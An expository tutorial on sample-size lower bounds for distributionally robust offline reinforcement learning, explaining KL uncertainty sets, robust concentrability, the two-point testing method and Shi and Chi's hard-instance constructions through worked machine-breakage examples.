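# Lower bounds on the data needed for distributionally robust offline reinforcement learning

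## What is a robust policy, and what data must it be learned from?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An agent acts, its environment changes in response, and each step gives a reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't act while it learns. Instead, it learns a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation, from a fixed log of past behaviour such as hospital treatment records. In distributionally robust offline reinforcement learning, the policy must also perform well in environments somewhat different from the one that produced the log, because hospitals change and robots trained in simulation are used in real buildings. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave an early formulation in *Finite-Sample Regret Bound for Distributionally Robust Offline Tabular Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm's shortfall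 from the best robust policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number n of data points grows, so halving the shortfall takes about four times as much data.

The starting amount of data, before any fourfold increase, depends on how long the task runs, how large a change the policy must withstand, and how well the logged data covers the situations that matter. A lower bound limits how small that amount can be. It is a sample size at which every algorithm, including those not yet invented, fails on some problem with at least a stated probability.

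### Decision problems and their value

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), with S states and A actions. At each step the agent observes a state s, picks an action a, collects a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These transition probabilities form the kernel, and "Markov" means that they depend only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns each state either an action or a probability distribution over actions.

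A finite-horizon MDP stops after H steps, and both kernel and policy may differ from one step to the next. The value of π from a state s is the expected total reward,

V^π(s) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H ], starting from s,

which is at most H. A discounted MDP never stops, but a reward t steps ahead counts only γ^t as much as an immediate one, for some discount factor γ below 1. The total then cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon. With γ = 0.9 it is 10 steps.

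Suppose a machine is either running or broken. Once broken, it stays broken and earns nothing. While running, it can operate at full speed, which earns 1 per step and breaks it with probability 0.1, or at low speed, which earns 0.4 per step and never breaks it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value V of always choosing full speed satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, because the machine earns 1 now and is still running one step later with probability 0.9. This gives V = 5.26, compared with 0.4 × 10 = 4 for low speed. Over ten steps without discounting, the values are 6.51 and 4, so full speed is the better policy in both cases.

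### The worst case over nearby environments

Suppose the machine is about to move to another factory, where it may break more often. The kernel of the old factory, the one that produced the data, is the nominal kernel P⁰. To describe "somewhat different" in numbers, the results at the centre of this subject use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x)/Q(x) ),

the expected log-likelihood ratio of P to Q when P is true. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. The uncertainty set of radius σ contains every kernel P with

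KL( P(· | s, a) ‖ P⁰(· | s, a) ) ≤ σ at every state-action pair (s, a),

and, with a finite horizon, at every step. At σ = 0 only the nominal kernel remains. The robust value of a policy, V^{π,σ}(s), is the lowest value it gets over all kernels in the set. An optimal robust policy π⋆ has the highest robust value there is, and an ε-optimal robust policy comes within ε of it.

For the machine at full speed, the worst kernel in the set has the largest breakage probability q′ that satisfies

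q′ log(q′/0.1) + (1−q′) log((1−q′)/0.9) ≤ σ.

Putting that q′ into the equation for V gives V = 1/(1 − 0.9(1−q′)).

| Radius σ | Worst breakage probability | Full speed, γ = 0.9 | Full speed, H = 10 | Low speed, either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 5.26 | 6.51 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.145 | 4.34 | 5.46 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.257 | 3.02 | 3.69 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.689 | 1.39 | 1.45 | 4 |
| 2.31 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

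In the discounted case, the optimal robust policy runs the machine at full speed when the radius σ is below about 0.021 and slowly when it is above.

The last column never changes because KL(P‖P⁰) is infinite if P gives any weight to a transition that P⁰ rules out. No kernel in the set, at any radius, lets the slow machine break. A KL set therefore allows changes in the probabilities of transitions that were possible under P⁰, but it excludes transitions that were impossible. Whether that suits a real factory depends on the factory, and the theorems below don't settle it.

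The last row shows that the worst case stops getting worse once σ reaches log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30. This is the KL divergence from the nominal kernel of a kernel under which breakage is certain, so at that radius the set already contains the worst outcome. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2022), the main source of lower bounds for logged data, states the general rule that the worst case drops to the value of the worst possible next state exactly when σ ≥ log(1/p), where p is the nominal probability of reaching that state.

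The calculation for the machine used one worst-case step over and over. In general this is the robust Bellman equation. Write Q(s, a) for the robust value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over P of Σ P(s′) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where P ranges over the distributions within σ of P⁰(· | s, a). With a finite horizon the factor γ drops out and the Q on the right belongs to the following step, so one can solve the equation backwards from the end.

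This recursion works because the radius applies to each state-action pair separately, a condition called rectangularity. Iyengar (2005), in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, proved that under this condition a robust form of the Bellman recursion holds and some deterministic policy is still optimal. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, treat the problem as a game in which a controller picks a policy and an adversary, who knows that policy, picks the environment. Under rectangularity, the adversary's choice at one pair doesn't restrict its choices at others, so it can minimise the controller's return pair by pair. The recursion fails for some weaker adversaries, whose choices at different actions are linked, because a controller with a memory can then learn something about the adversary from earlier steps, and an equation that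 depends only on the current state leaves that information out. Separate limits add some pessimism, since they allow the worst case at every pair at the same time.

Each minimisation in the Bellman equation runs over a whole probability distribution, but convex duality turns it into a search for one number λ ≥ 0. The worst-case expectation of the next value V equals the maximum over λ of

−λ log E[ exp(−V/λ) ] − λσ,

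with the expectation under P⁰. The worst kernel reweights the nominal one in favour of bad outcomes by a factor proportional to exp(−V/λ). For the machine at σ = 0.1 this multiplies the odds of breaking by about 3.1, from 1 to 9 up to roughly 1 to 2.9. An ordinary expected value is linear in the transition probabilities. Here the nominal probabilities sit inside a logarithm, with a λ that depends on them as well, and this makes errors in estimating them much harder to track.

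### Logs and simulators

The learner does not know the nominal kernel P⁰ and has to estimate it from a log of transitions. In the finite-horizon setting of Shi and Chi, the log consists of K independent trajectories of length H, giving T = KH transitions. Actions follow a behaviour policy, which is the policy of the doctor or machine operator who produced the log, and next states are drawn from P⁰. In their discounted setting, the log consists of N independent transitions (s, a, s′), where (s, a) is drawn from a fixed distribution and s′ is then drawn from P⁰.

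Independently sampled transitions are easier to analyse than trajectories, whose steps depend on each other. Che (2025) notes in *A Tutorial* that independent sampling can also include transitions from states that the behaviour policy would hardly ever reach. For trajectories, Shi and Chi remove the dependence using a method from earlier work on offline learning. They split the data in two and use the counts in one half to decide how many transitions to keep from the other. With high probability, the resulting sample behaves as if its transitions were independent.

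A generative model is a simulator that returns a next state from any state-action pair on request. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) and *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) both assume one. In both papers the learner draws N samples from each pair, NSA in all, so N is the number of samples per pair there but the size of the whole dataset in Shi and Chi's discounted results. A simulator lets the learner choose which state-action pairs to sample. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that the analyst of a fixed log cannot change the assignments that produced it. If the operator never ran the machine at full speed, no analysis of the log can recover how often full speed breaks it, but a few hundred requests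 to a simulator would give an estimate.

Both sources of data provide transitions from the nominal kernel and none from the environment where the policy will be deployed.

### Two gaps, of which data closes one

A robust offline learner thus faces two gaps, one between the estimated and true nominal kernels and one between the true nominal kernel and the environment where the policy is deployed. In *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023) call these model estimation uncertainty and environment uncertainty, and their algorithm is pessimistic about both.

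More data shrinks the estimation gap but leaves the allowed shift unchanged. After n steps at full speed, the observed breakage rate has a standard error of 0.3/√n, which is 0.03 after 100 steps and 0.003 after 10,000. With σ = 0.1 and an unlimited log, the learner can determine the old breakage rate of 0.1 exactly but must still plan for 0.257. Its robust value for full speed converges to 3.02, and the difference between that and 5.26 is due entirely to the guarantee.

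The gaps interact because the learner must compute the worst case around an estimated centre. Suppose the learner estimates a breakage rate of 0.13 from 100 steps, when the true rate is 0.10. At σ = 0.1, the computed worst case rises from 0.257 to 0.301, so an error of 0.03 in the estimated rate becomes an error of 0.044 in the worst case.

Wang and Zou (2023), in *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also optimise a worst case over a set of kernels around an estimate, but their goal is a good policy for the environment that produced the log. Their set accounts for sampling error, so its radius shrinks with the number of visits n to a state-action pair, as 1/√n in their first construction and 1/n in their second. With unlimited data, the set shrinks to the true kernel and the robustness disappears. In the problem treated here, the radius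 σ is chosen in advance as part of the problem definition and stays fixed as the log grows.

### How well the log covers the problem

The number of transitions alone says little about a log, since a million records of the wrong action are worth nothing. Shi and Chi measure coverage with the robust concentrability coefficient C_rob. Let d⋆(s, a; h, P) be the probability that the optimal robust policy, working in environment P, is in state s at step h and takes action a. Let d_b(s, a; h) be the same probability for the behaviour policy in the nominal environment. Then

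C_rob = max of min{ d⋆(s, a; h, P), 1/S } / d_b(s, a; h),

where the maximum runs over all s, a and h and over all kernels P in the uncertainty set, and 0/0 counts as 0. In the discounted setting the step h disappears, and d⋆ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends at the pair. A small C_rob means a good log. An infinite one means that the optimal robust policy would, in some allowed environment, use a pair that the log never shows.

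The coefficient is robust because it takes the maximum over the set of allowed environments. The log must therefore cover the state-action pairs that π⋆ would visit in the old environment and in the shifted ones. It can omit pairs that π⋆ never visits in any allowed environment.

Clipping at 1/S reduces the share of the log needed for pairs that π⋆ visits often. Without clipping, a pair at which π⋆ spends all its time would need a matching share of the log. Clipping caps each pair's probability under π⋆ at 1/S, so the coefficient can be up to S times smaller than the unclipped one. The coefficient is always at least 1/S, because at any step some state has probability at least 1/S under π⋆ and d_b is at most 1.

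Suppose a cautious operator has only run the machine at low speed. At σ = 0.1 the optimal robust policy also runs it at low speed. The clipped numerator is 1/2, all the logged data are at the right state-action pair, and C_rob = 1/2, the best possible value with two states. At σ = 0.01 the optimal robust policy runs the machine at full speed. The log contains no examples of that, so C_rob is infinite. A larger radius can therefore make a log more useful, because π⋆ changes with σ. For a fixed policy it cannot, because a larger set only adds environments to cover. The example favors robustness because the logged action happens to be the safe one.

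Uniform sampling gives a useful reference point. If every pair is equally likely in the data at every step, then d_b = 1/(SA) everywhere, the clipped numerator is at most 1/S, and

C_rob ≤ (1/S) / (1/(SA)) = A.

The product S·C_rob is then at most SA, the number of state-action pairs, so we can compare a logged-data bound containing S·C_rob with a simulator bound containing SA.

The other quantity that the KL bounds need is P_min, the smallest positive transition probability of the nominal kernel. In the offline results the minimum covers only the actions that the optimal robust policy takes:

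P_min = min of P⁰(s′ | s, π⋆(s)) over all s and s′ for which it is positive,

and over all steps when the horizon is finite. For the machine at σ = 0.01 this is 0.1. At σ = 0.1 the optimal policy runs slowly, every transition under it is certain, and P_min = 1. Wang, Bastian and colleagues take the minimum over all pairs instead, which gives 0.1 at both radii. Their version can never exceed the offline one, so two bounds that both contain 1/P_min may be talking about quite different numbers.

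Rare transitions matter because a KL set can greatly increase their probability. At σ = 0.1, a breakage probability of 0.001 can rise to about 0.037, but the log contains on average only one breakage per thousand visits. The robust value may then depend on an event that the data contain once or not at all.

### What a minimax lower bound asserts

An upper bound on the sample size concerns one particular algorithm, which succeeds on every problem in a class once it has that much data. A minimax lower bound runs the other way: for every algorithm there is a problem in the class on which it fails if it has less. In symbols, write π̂ for the policy that an algorithm produces from its data, and θ for a problem in the class. The lower bounds of Shi and Chi have the form

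min over algorithms, max over θ, of Prob_θ( V⋆ − V^{π̂} > ε ) ≥ 1/8,

whenever the sample is smaller than a stated size. Both values here are robust values, averaged over the initial state, and the probability refers to the randomness of the data. A failure rate of one in eight may look mild, but it rules out any promise of success with, say, 95% probability, and it comes from showing that the data cannot reliably tell apart problems that call for different policies.

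The lower bound means that for every algorithm with too little data, the class contains a problem on which it fails, but that problem may differ from one algorithm to another. No single problem is hard for every algorithm. A program that ignores its log and always prints "low speed" solves the machine problem at σ = 0.1 perfectly without data, though it fails on some other machine in the class. The bound therefore describes the difficulty of a class of problems, fixed by quantities such as S, H, σ, C_rob and P_min. A typical problem in the class may need far less data than the bound.

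If an upper and a lower bound match up to constant and logarithmic factors, the algorithm behind the upper bound is minimax optimal up to those factors, meaning that no other algorithm can improve on its worst case by more than that. If the gap is larger, either the algorithm uses more data than necessary or the problems used to prove the lower bound are not hard enough, and we can't tell which from the bounds alone.

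## How can a testing problem show that a learner needs more data?

A lower bound has to hold for every algorithm, and nobody can examine them all. The usual solution, called the two-point method, is to show that a successful learner could also solve the simpler problem of deciding which of two known environments produced the log. A given amount of data limits how well any procedure can do that, so it limits the learner too. Tsybakov's standard textbook, *Nonparametric Estimation*, explains the method for statistical estimation in general, and Shi and Chi apply it to robust policies.

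### From a policy to a test

Suppose the log came from one of two machines, A and B, and the learner doesn't know which. Both have the same rewards as in the earlier example. Neither breaks at low speed, but B breaks slightly more often than A at full speed. The numbers below are for σ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal breakage probability at full speed | 0.040 | 0.055 |
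| Worst-case breakage probability | 0.154 | 0.182 |
| Robust value of full speed | 4.20 | 3.79 |
| Robust value of low speed | 4 | 4 |

The optimal robust policy runs A at full speed and B at low speed, and choosing the wrong speed loses about 0.2 on either machine. A policy can hedge by picking the speed at random. The best hedge chooses full speed about 27% of the time and loses about 0.105 on each machine, so if ε = 0.1, no policy is ε-optimal on both.

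Any learner can be turned into a test of whether machine A or machine B produced the log, because no policy is ε-optimal on both. The test runs the learner on the log and computes the robust value of the resulting policy on each machine, which is possible because both kernels are known. It then picks the machine on which the policy is ε-optimal, or picks at random if there isn't one. Whenever the learner succeeds, its policy is ε-optimal only on the true machine, so the test is right. A learner that succeeds with probability above 7/8 on each machine therefore gives a test that is right at least as often. If the log is too short for any test to be this accurate, no learner can succeed this often either.

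The lower bound applies even if the learner is not given the information that there are only two candidate problems. That information can only make the task easier, so a bound that holds for two candidates also holds for any larger class that contains them.

Shi and Chi use a pair of problems in which the correct first action differs, and there the test is even simpler. They prove that in either problem the shortfall of a learned policy π̂ is at least

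2ε × (1 − probability that π̂ takes the correct action).

So if π̂ has a shortfall of at most ε, it takes the correct action at least half the time. The test selects the problem in which the action π̂ takes most often is correct.

### The limit on every test

Let P₀ and P₁ now stand for the distributions of the whole log in the two problems. A test can make two errors, guessing 1 when the truth is 0 and guessing 0 when the truth is 1. Theorem 2.2 in Tsybakov's book implies that for every test

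larger error probability ≥ ¼ exp( −KL(P₀‖P₁) ).

The proof is short. Write p₀(x) and p₁(x) for the probabilities of a particular log x in the two problems. If the test guesses 1 on seeing x, that log adds p₀(x) to the first error probability. If it guesses 0, the log adds p₁(x) to the second. Either way x contributes at least the smaller of the two numbers, and guessing at random doesn't help. The two error probabilities therefore sum to at least

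m = Σ min( p₀(x), p₁(x) ),

the overlap of the two distributions, and the larger error is at least m/2. For a single toss of a fair coin against a coin with a 0.55 chance of heads, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, so one toss is almost useless.

The remaining step relates the overlap to KL divergence. The minimum and the maximum of p₀ and p₁ multiply to p₀p₁, and the maxima sum to 2 − m. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

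( Σ √(p₀p₁) )² ≤ m(2 − m) ≤ 2m.

The sum on the left is also the expectation, under P₀, of exp(½ log(p₁/p₀)). By Jensen's inequality, the expectation of an exponential is at least the exponential of the expectation, which here is exp(−½ KL(P₀‖P₁)). Squaring gives 2m ≥ exp(−KL(P₀‖P₁)), so m/2 ≥ ¼ exp(−KL(P₀‖P₁)), which is the bound in the theorem.

The bound m ≥ ½ exp(−KL) is the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) traces it to two papers by Bretagnolle and Huber from 1978 and 1979, and improves the constant from 0.5 to about 0.69.

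If KL(P₀‖P₁) ≤ log 2 ≈ 0.693, the larger error is at least ¼ × ½ = 1/8. This gives the failure probability of 1/8 in Shi and Chi's theorems. They choose two problems, compute how the KL divergence between them grows with the amount of logged data, and find the sample size at which it reaches log 2. With less data, every learner fails to be ε-optimal in one of the two problems with probability at least 1/8.

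The argument does not depend on the exact value log 2. Theorem 2.2 has a second bound, (1 − √(KL/2))/2, which follows from Pinsker's inequality. It guarantees an error of at least 0.206 at KL = log 2 and 1/8 at KL = 1.125, so Shi and Chi could have ruled out samples about 60% larger by the same argument. They care about how the sample size grows with the horizon, the radius and other parameters, which a constant factor does not change.

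### Telling two coins apart

KL divergence is convenient here because it adds across independent tosses. The probability of a sequence of n tosses is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and the KL divergence between two coins after n tosses is n times the divergence for one toss. A similar rule holds for the dependent steps of a logged trajectory.

Take a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability 0.55. The KL divergence per toss is

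0.5 log(0.5/0.55) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.45) = 0.00503,

and log 2 / 0.00503 = 137.9. With 137 tosses or fewer, every test errs with probability at least 1/8 on one of the coins. In general, if the second coin has bias 0.5 + b with b small, the divergence is about 2b² per toss, and the threshold is about 0.35/b². Halving the difference between the coins quadruples the number of tosses.

The bound of 137 tosses is too low by a factor of nearly four in this example. The best test counts heads and compares the total with a cutoff. By a normal approximation, its error after 137 tosses is about 28% on each coin, and it needs about 530 tosses to bring both errors down to 1/8. Like the bound, the number of tosses the best test needs is proportional to 1/b². Tsybakov describes rough constants of this kind as the tradeoff for a method that applies to any estimation problem.

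Rare events behave differently. The lecture notes *Information and Coding Theory* (Tulsiani, 2025) include an exercise about two coins that rarely land heads, one of which does so twice as often as the other.

| Chance of heads, two coins | KL per toss | Tosses that still leave an error of at least 1/8 | Expected heads from the first coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.55 | 0.00503 | 137 | 68.5 |
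| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.0367 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.00312 | 222 | 2.2 |
| 0.001 and 0.002 | 0.000307 | 2,255 | 2.3 |

In the last three rows, the number of tosses grows at least tenfold each time heads become ten times rarer, while the expected number of heads stays near two. Almost all the tosses come up tails whichever coin it is, and a tail is very weak evidence of which coin produced it. If the chance of heads is p, the observer needs a number of tosses proportional to 1/p to see even a couple of heads.

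For a fixed absolute difference in probability, two coins are easier to tell apart when heads is rare. The coins in the last row differ by 0.001. Telling a fair coin from one with a 0.501 chance of heads, which is the same difference, has a higher threshold of about 347,000 tosses. Rare events require a lot of data only when a tiny absolute difference in their probability changes which policy is best, and a KL uncertainty set can cause this. At σ = 0.1, nominal probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002 have worst cases of about 0.037 and 0.046, so a difference of 0.001 in the data becomes a difference of about 0.008 in the worst-case environment.

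Each full-speed step from the running state breaks one machine with probability 0.04 and the other with probability 0.055. The divergence between these two distributions is 0.00238 per step, and the threshold is 291 steps. If a learner has 291 or fewer such steps, then on at least one of the machines it has at least a 1/8 chance of failing to get within 0.1 of the optimal robust value. Low-speed steps have the same distribution on both machines, so they don't help distinguish them, however many the log contains.

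That calculation put machine A first in KL(P₀‖P₁). The other order gives 0.00263 per step and a threshold of 263. Tulsiani points out that either order is valid, because the overlap is the same whichever distribution comes first. The smaller divergence gives the better lower bound.

### Far apart in value, close in data

A strong bound requires two problems whose values differ enough that no policy suits both, but whose data are so similar that even a long log isn't enough to distinguish them. The lecture notes *Minimax Lower Bounds* make the same point about estimation, where the two candidates must differ a lot as answers but produce very similar observations. These requirements conflict, because moving the two breakage probabilities apart increases the loss from a wrong decision but also makes the machines easier to tell apart.

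It is possible to work out the best compromise when the problems differ in one transition probability by a small amount Δ. The value lost by a wrong choice, G, is then roughly proportional to Δ, while the KL divergence per informative sample is roughly proportional to Δ². A policy that hedges evenly loses about G/2, so G has to be about 2ε. Choosing the smallest Δ that achieves this gives a threshold of

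n ≈ ( log 2 / 4ε² ) × ( G² / KL per sample ).

The last factor hardly depends on Δ because Δ² cancels. For the machines, G is 0.2, and the formula again gives 291. The formula also shows why 1/ε² appears in many sample-size bounds. Halving ε halves the Δ needed, which divides the information in each sample by four.

Everything else about the problem affects the bound through the ratio of G² to KL. A longer horizon can raise G, since one mistake may affect more future rewards. Poor coverage lowers the average KL divergence per logged transition, since most transitions come from places where the two problems agree. When C_rob is infinite, we can choose two problems that differ only at a state-action pair missing from the log, so the divergence is zero however long the log is. The lower bounds for robust learning all come from a ratio of this kind, and the main task in proving them is to find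 problems that make it large.

A poorly chosen pair of problems gives a valid lower bound that is too small to be useful. Tsybakov gives an example in which a statistician observes a function, with noise, at n evenly spaced points and wants to estimate it everywhere. The two candidates are the zero function and a rapid sine wave that crosses zero at exactly those n points. The data have the same distribution under both, so no test can do better than guessing. But the wave has a height of only 1/(2πn), so mistaking one function for the other adds little error. With n = 1,000 the height is about 0.00016, while the true minimax error is of the order of (log n / n)^{1/3}, or about 0.19. The bound is also useless if the two problems are so different that they never produce the same log, because a test can then tell them apart without error and the bound is zero.

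### The price of a smaller failure probability

The same inequality gives a bound at any failure probability. If a test errs with probability at most δ in both problems, then δ ≥ ¼ exp(−KL), which rearranges to

KL(P₀‖P₁) ≥ log( 1/(4δ) ).

*Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) states the condition in this form, and *High-probability minimax lower bounds* (Ma, Verchand and Samworth, 2024) derives a slightly stronger one with log(1/(4δ(1−δ))) on the right. Since KL is proportional to the number of samples, the sample size must grow at least in proportion to log(1/(4δ)). For the coins with biases 0.5 and 0.55, an error of at most 1% requires at least 641 tosses, and an error of at most 0.1% requires at least 1,099. Each further tenfold reduction in the error adds about 458 tosses to the minimum.

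Pinsker's inequality can't show this, even though it gives the better bound at an error of 1/8. It gives no information once KL reaches 2, which happens here after about 398 tosses, so it can't prove that more tosses are needed, however small δ becomes. Canonne (2022) uses this coin problem in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* to argue for the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality. That inequality never becomes vacuous, and as a bound on 1 − m it is weaker than Pinsker's by at most a factor of √2.

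Shi and Chi fix the failure probability δ at 1/8, so their lower bounds contain no factor that depends on δ, though the two-point argument would supply one. Comparisons between upper and lower bounds rarely include this factor either. For example, *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) omits logarithms of 1/δ and of the other parameters when it states how much data an algorithm needs.

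### Many unknowns at once

The two-point method uses only two candidate problems, so the learner has a single yes-or-no question to answer. A real learner may face thousands of separate unknowns. Even if each is easy to determine alone, getting nearly all of them right can take far more data than the method's lower bound indicates.

Ma and colleagues show the size of the gap in a simple case. Suppose each of n samples is a list of d independent normal measurements with variance 1, and the aim is to estimate all d means. The smallest total squared error that any estimator can guarantee with probability 1 − δ is, up to constants,

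d/n + log(1/δ)/n.

Two hypotheses that differ in a single mean are enough to prove the second term, but two hypotheses can't prove the first. With d = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, log(1/δ) is 4.6, so the bound from two hypotheses accounts for less than 1% of the error. To prove the first term, Ma and colleagues use 2^d hypotheses, one for each choice of which means to shift.

An MDP poses the same difficulty when each of its H steps has its own unknown correct action. For small radii, Shi and Chi therefore use a family of at least e^{H/8} problems, any two of which have different correct actions at an eighth or more of the steps. Statisticians call such a family a packing and often use Fano's inequality to bound the error of a test that tries to tell its members apart. For large radii, Shi and Chi need only two problems, because a single uncertain transition at the first step can then decide the reward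 for the rest of the episode.

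## Which pair of problems makes robust learning expensive?

In the two problems that Shi and Chi use for a large KL radius, the decisive first step fails so rarely in the nominal environment that a learner who cared only about that environment could ignore the risk, but it fails often under the worst kernel in a large uncertainty set. The worst-case failure rate depends on the nominal probability of failure, and estimating the probability of such a rare event precisely takes a lot of data.

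### One risky step

The construction is a variant of the machine from the earlier examples. The machine is running at step 1, and the operator chooses between two actions. One keeps the machine running with probability p = 1 − α, and the other with the slightly lower probability q = 1 − α − Δ. From step 2 onwards the state does not change, so a running machine earns 1 at every step until the end and a broken one earns nothing. The safer action is action 0 in problem 0 and action 1 in problem 1.

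Swapping the actions gives both problems the same best robust value and the same P_min, so they differ only in which action is safer. Unlike machines A and B, the swapped pair doesn't need a low-speed option with a reward between the values of two other choices.

Freezing the state keeps the worst case simple. A KL set cannot alter a transition that is certain under the nominal kernel, so the worst kernel can differ from the nominal one only at step 1. Write Ber(p) for a single trial that succeeds with probability p. The worst-case probability x that the machine keeps running is the solution below p of

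KL( Ber(x) ‖ Ber(p) ) = σ,

which exists as long as σ is less than log(1/α). The robust value of the action is then 1 + (H − 1)x, because the machine earns 1 at step 1 whatever happens and H − 1 more if it survives.

Let x_p and x_q be the worst-case survival probabilities of the safer and the riskier action. A policy that picks the safer action with probability w has the robust value

1 + (H − 1)( w·x_p + (1 − w)·x_q ),

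since the radius applies to each action separately. Its shortfall from the optimum is (1 − w)(H − 1)(x_p − x_q). If (H − 1)(x_p − x_q) is at least 2ε, the shortfall is at least 2ε(1 − w), which is the inequality that turns a learned policy into a test. What remains is to find how small Δ can be while still producing a gap of that size.

### How a tiny difference grows

The derivation here is an explanation of the Δ that Shi and Chi choose, and it does not reproduce their proof. Written out, the equation for x is

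x log(x/p) + (1 − x) log( (1 − x)/(1 − p) ) = σ.

Increase p a little while keeping σ fixed, and x must change to keep the left-hand side constant. The derivative of the left-hand side with respect to x is log[ x(1 − p) / (p(1 − x)) ], and its derivative with respect to p is (p − x)/(p(1 − p)). Implicit differentiation gives the worst-case sensitivity, which is how much the worst-case probability moves for each unit of change in the nominal one:

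dx/dp = [ (p − x) / (p(1 − p)) ] / log[ p(1 − x) / (x(1 − p)) ].

The denominator p(1 − p) is close to α when α is small, so the sensitivity is roughly 1/α divided by a logarithm. For the radii the theorem covers, that logarithm is of the same order as σ, and p − x is never close to zero. The sensitivity is therefore of order 1/(ασ), lying between about 1/(8ασ) and 1/(ασ).

There is a simpler way to see where the logarithm comes from. Moving a probability of 1 − x onto an event that nominally has probability α costs about (1 − x) log(1/α) in KL divergence, less a correction of at most log 2. Setting the cost equal to the budget σ gives

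1 − x ≈ ( σ + correction ) / log(1/α).

The worst-case probability of breaking therefore depends on α through log(1/α), so the *relative* change in α matters. A 10% increase has a similar effect on log(1/α) whether α is one in a thousand or one in a billion. In the nominal environment, only the absolute change matters, and it is tiny for an event this rare.

The table shows how this affects the value of an action over H = 10,000 steps when the radius is σ = log(10⁶) − 5.5 ≈ 8.32.

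| Nominal probability of breaking, α | Worst-case probability of breaking | Sensitivity dx/dp | Nominal value | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.930 | 790 | 9,999.00 | 698 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.649 | 45,000 | 9,999.99 | 3,513 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.434 | 21 million | just under 10,000 | 5,657 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.324 | 12 billion | just under 10,000 | 6,763 |
| 0 | 0 | | 10,000 | 10,000 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the nominal value changes by 1, while the robust value rises from 698 to 10,000. More than 3,000 of that rise occurs as the breakage probability drops from one in a trillion to zero, because a KL set excludes breakage only if it is nominally impossible. A learner that has never seen the machine break can't tell those two cases apart. The sensitivity tends to infinity as α goes to zero.

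### A ten per cent error in a one-in-a-million risk

Suppose α = 10⁻⁶, with the same horizon and radius, and the riskier action breaks the machine 10% more often, so Δ = 10⁻⁷.

| | Safer action | Riskier action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal probability of breaking | 0.0000010 | 0.0000011 | 0.0000001 |
| Worst-case probability of surviving | 0.3512 | 0.3469 | 0.0043 |
| Nominal value | 9,999.990 | 9,999.989 | 0.001 |
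| Robust value | 3,512.5 | 3,469.4 | 43.1 |

In the nominal environment, choosing the wrong action loses a thousandth of one step's reward, so an operator who cares only about that environment can choose at random without any data. But the wrong action's robust value is about 43 lower than the right one's. The best hedge picks each action half the time and loses 21.5 in both problems, so no policy is within 21 of the optimum in both.

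The sensitivity formula predicts a gap of 45, but the true gap is 43. The formula uses the slope at the safer action, which slightly overstates the change across the whole interval because the sensitivity falls as α rises.

To choose well, the learner must learn which action breaks the machine 10% more often. The KL divergence between the outcome distributions in the two problems is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ or 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ per visit to the starting state, depending on the action taken. Dividing log 2 by the average gives about 145 million visits. If the expected number of visits is lower, every learner has at least a 1/8 chance of falling short by more than 21 in one of the two problems.

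Even 145 million visits are too few because breakages are so rare. If the log divides those visits equally between the actions, it contains on average 73 breakages from the safer action and 80 from the riskier one. The difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 12, which is larger than its average of 7. As with the coins, the threshold is too low by a factor of nearly four, since a test that compares the counts needs roughly 560 million visits to bring its error down to 1/8.

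The rarity of the event causes both the high stakes and the slow learning. If α were 0.1 and the riskier action again broke the machine 10% more often, the KL divergence per visit would be about 100,000 times larger. But at a radius of 8.32, the machine would be certain to break under the worst kernel whichever action was taken, so the choice between them would not matter.

### Choosing Δ for a given ε

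The example derived the tolerable shortfall from a given Δ, but the proof starts from ε and requires the smallest Δ that makes the value gap 2ε.

The gap is about HΔ times the sensitivity. Since the sensitivity falls as the breakage probability grows, the safe choice is its value at the riskier action, where the breakage probability is α + Δ. The requirement becomes

HΔ / ( (α + Δ)σ ) ≥ a constant times ε,

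and this is why Shi and Chi choose Δ proportional to σ(α + Δ)ε/H. Δ stands on both sides of that definition, but the equation is linear in Δ and has a single solution. As long as ε is small compared with H/σ, the solution is a small fraction of α, and the two breakage probabilities are then nearly equal.

Up to constants, Δ/α is therefore σε/H. When ε is a small part of the horizon, the probabilities of two rare events need to differ only by a small *relative* amount. An equal gap in the nominal value would require Δ itself to be about ε/H. With H = 10,000 and ε = 21, the probability of breaking would have to differ by about 0.004, tens of thousands of times more than the 10⁻⁷ that suffices for the robust value.

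### From one visit to a whole log

The two problems share the same initial state distribution, behaviour policy and transition probabilities after step 1, so their data distributions differ only because of the transitions at step 1. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product with one factor for each action and each transition. Its logarithm is a sum, so KL divergence adds up along a trajectory much as it does over coin tosses, with each state-action pair weighted by how often the log reaches it. The total is therefore the expected number of visits to the running state at step 1 multiplied by the average divergence per visit.
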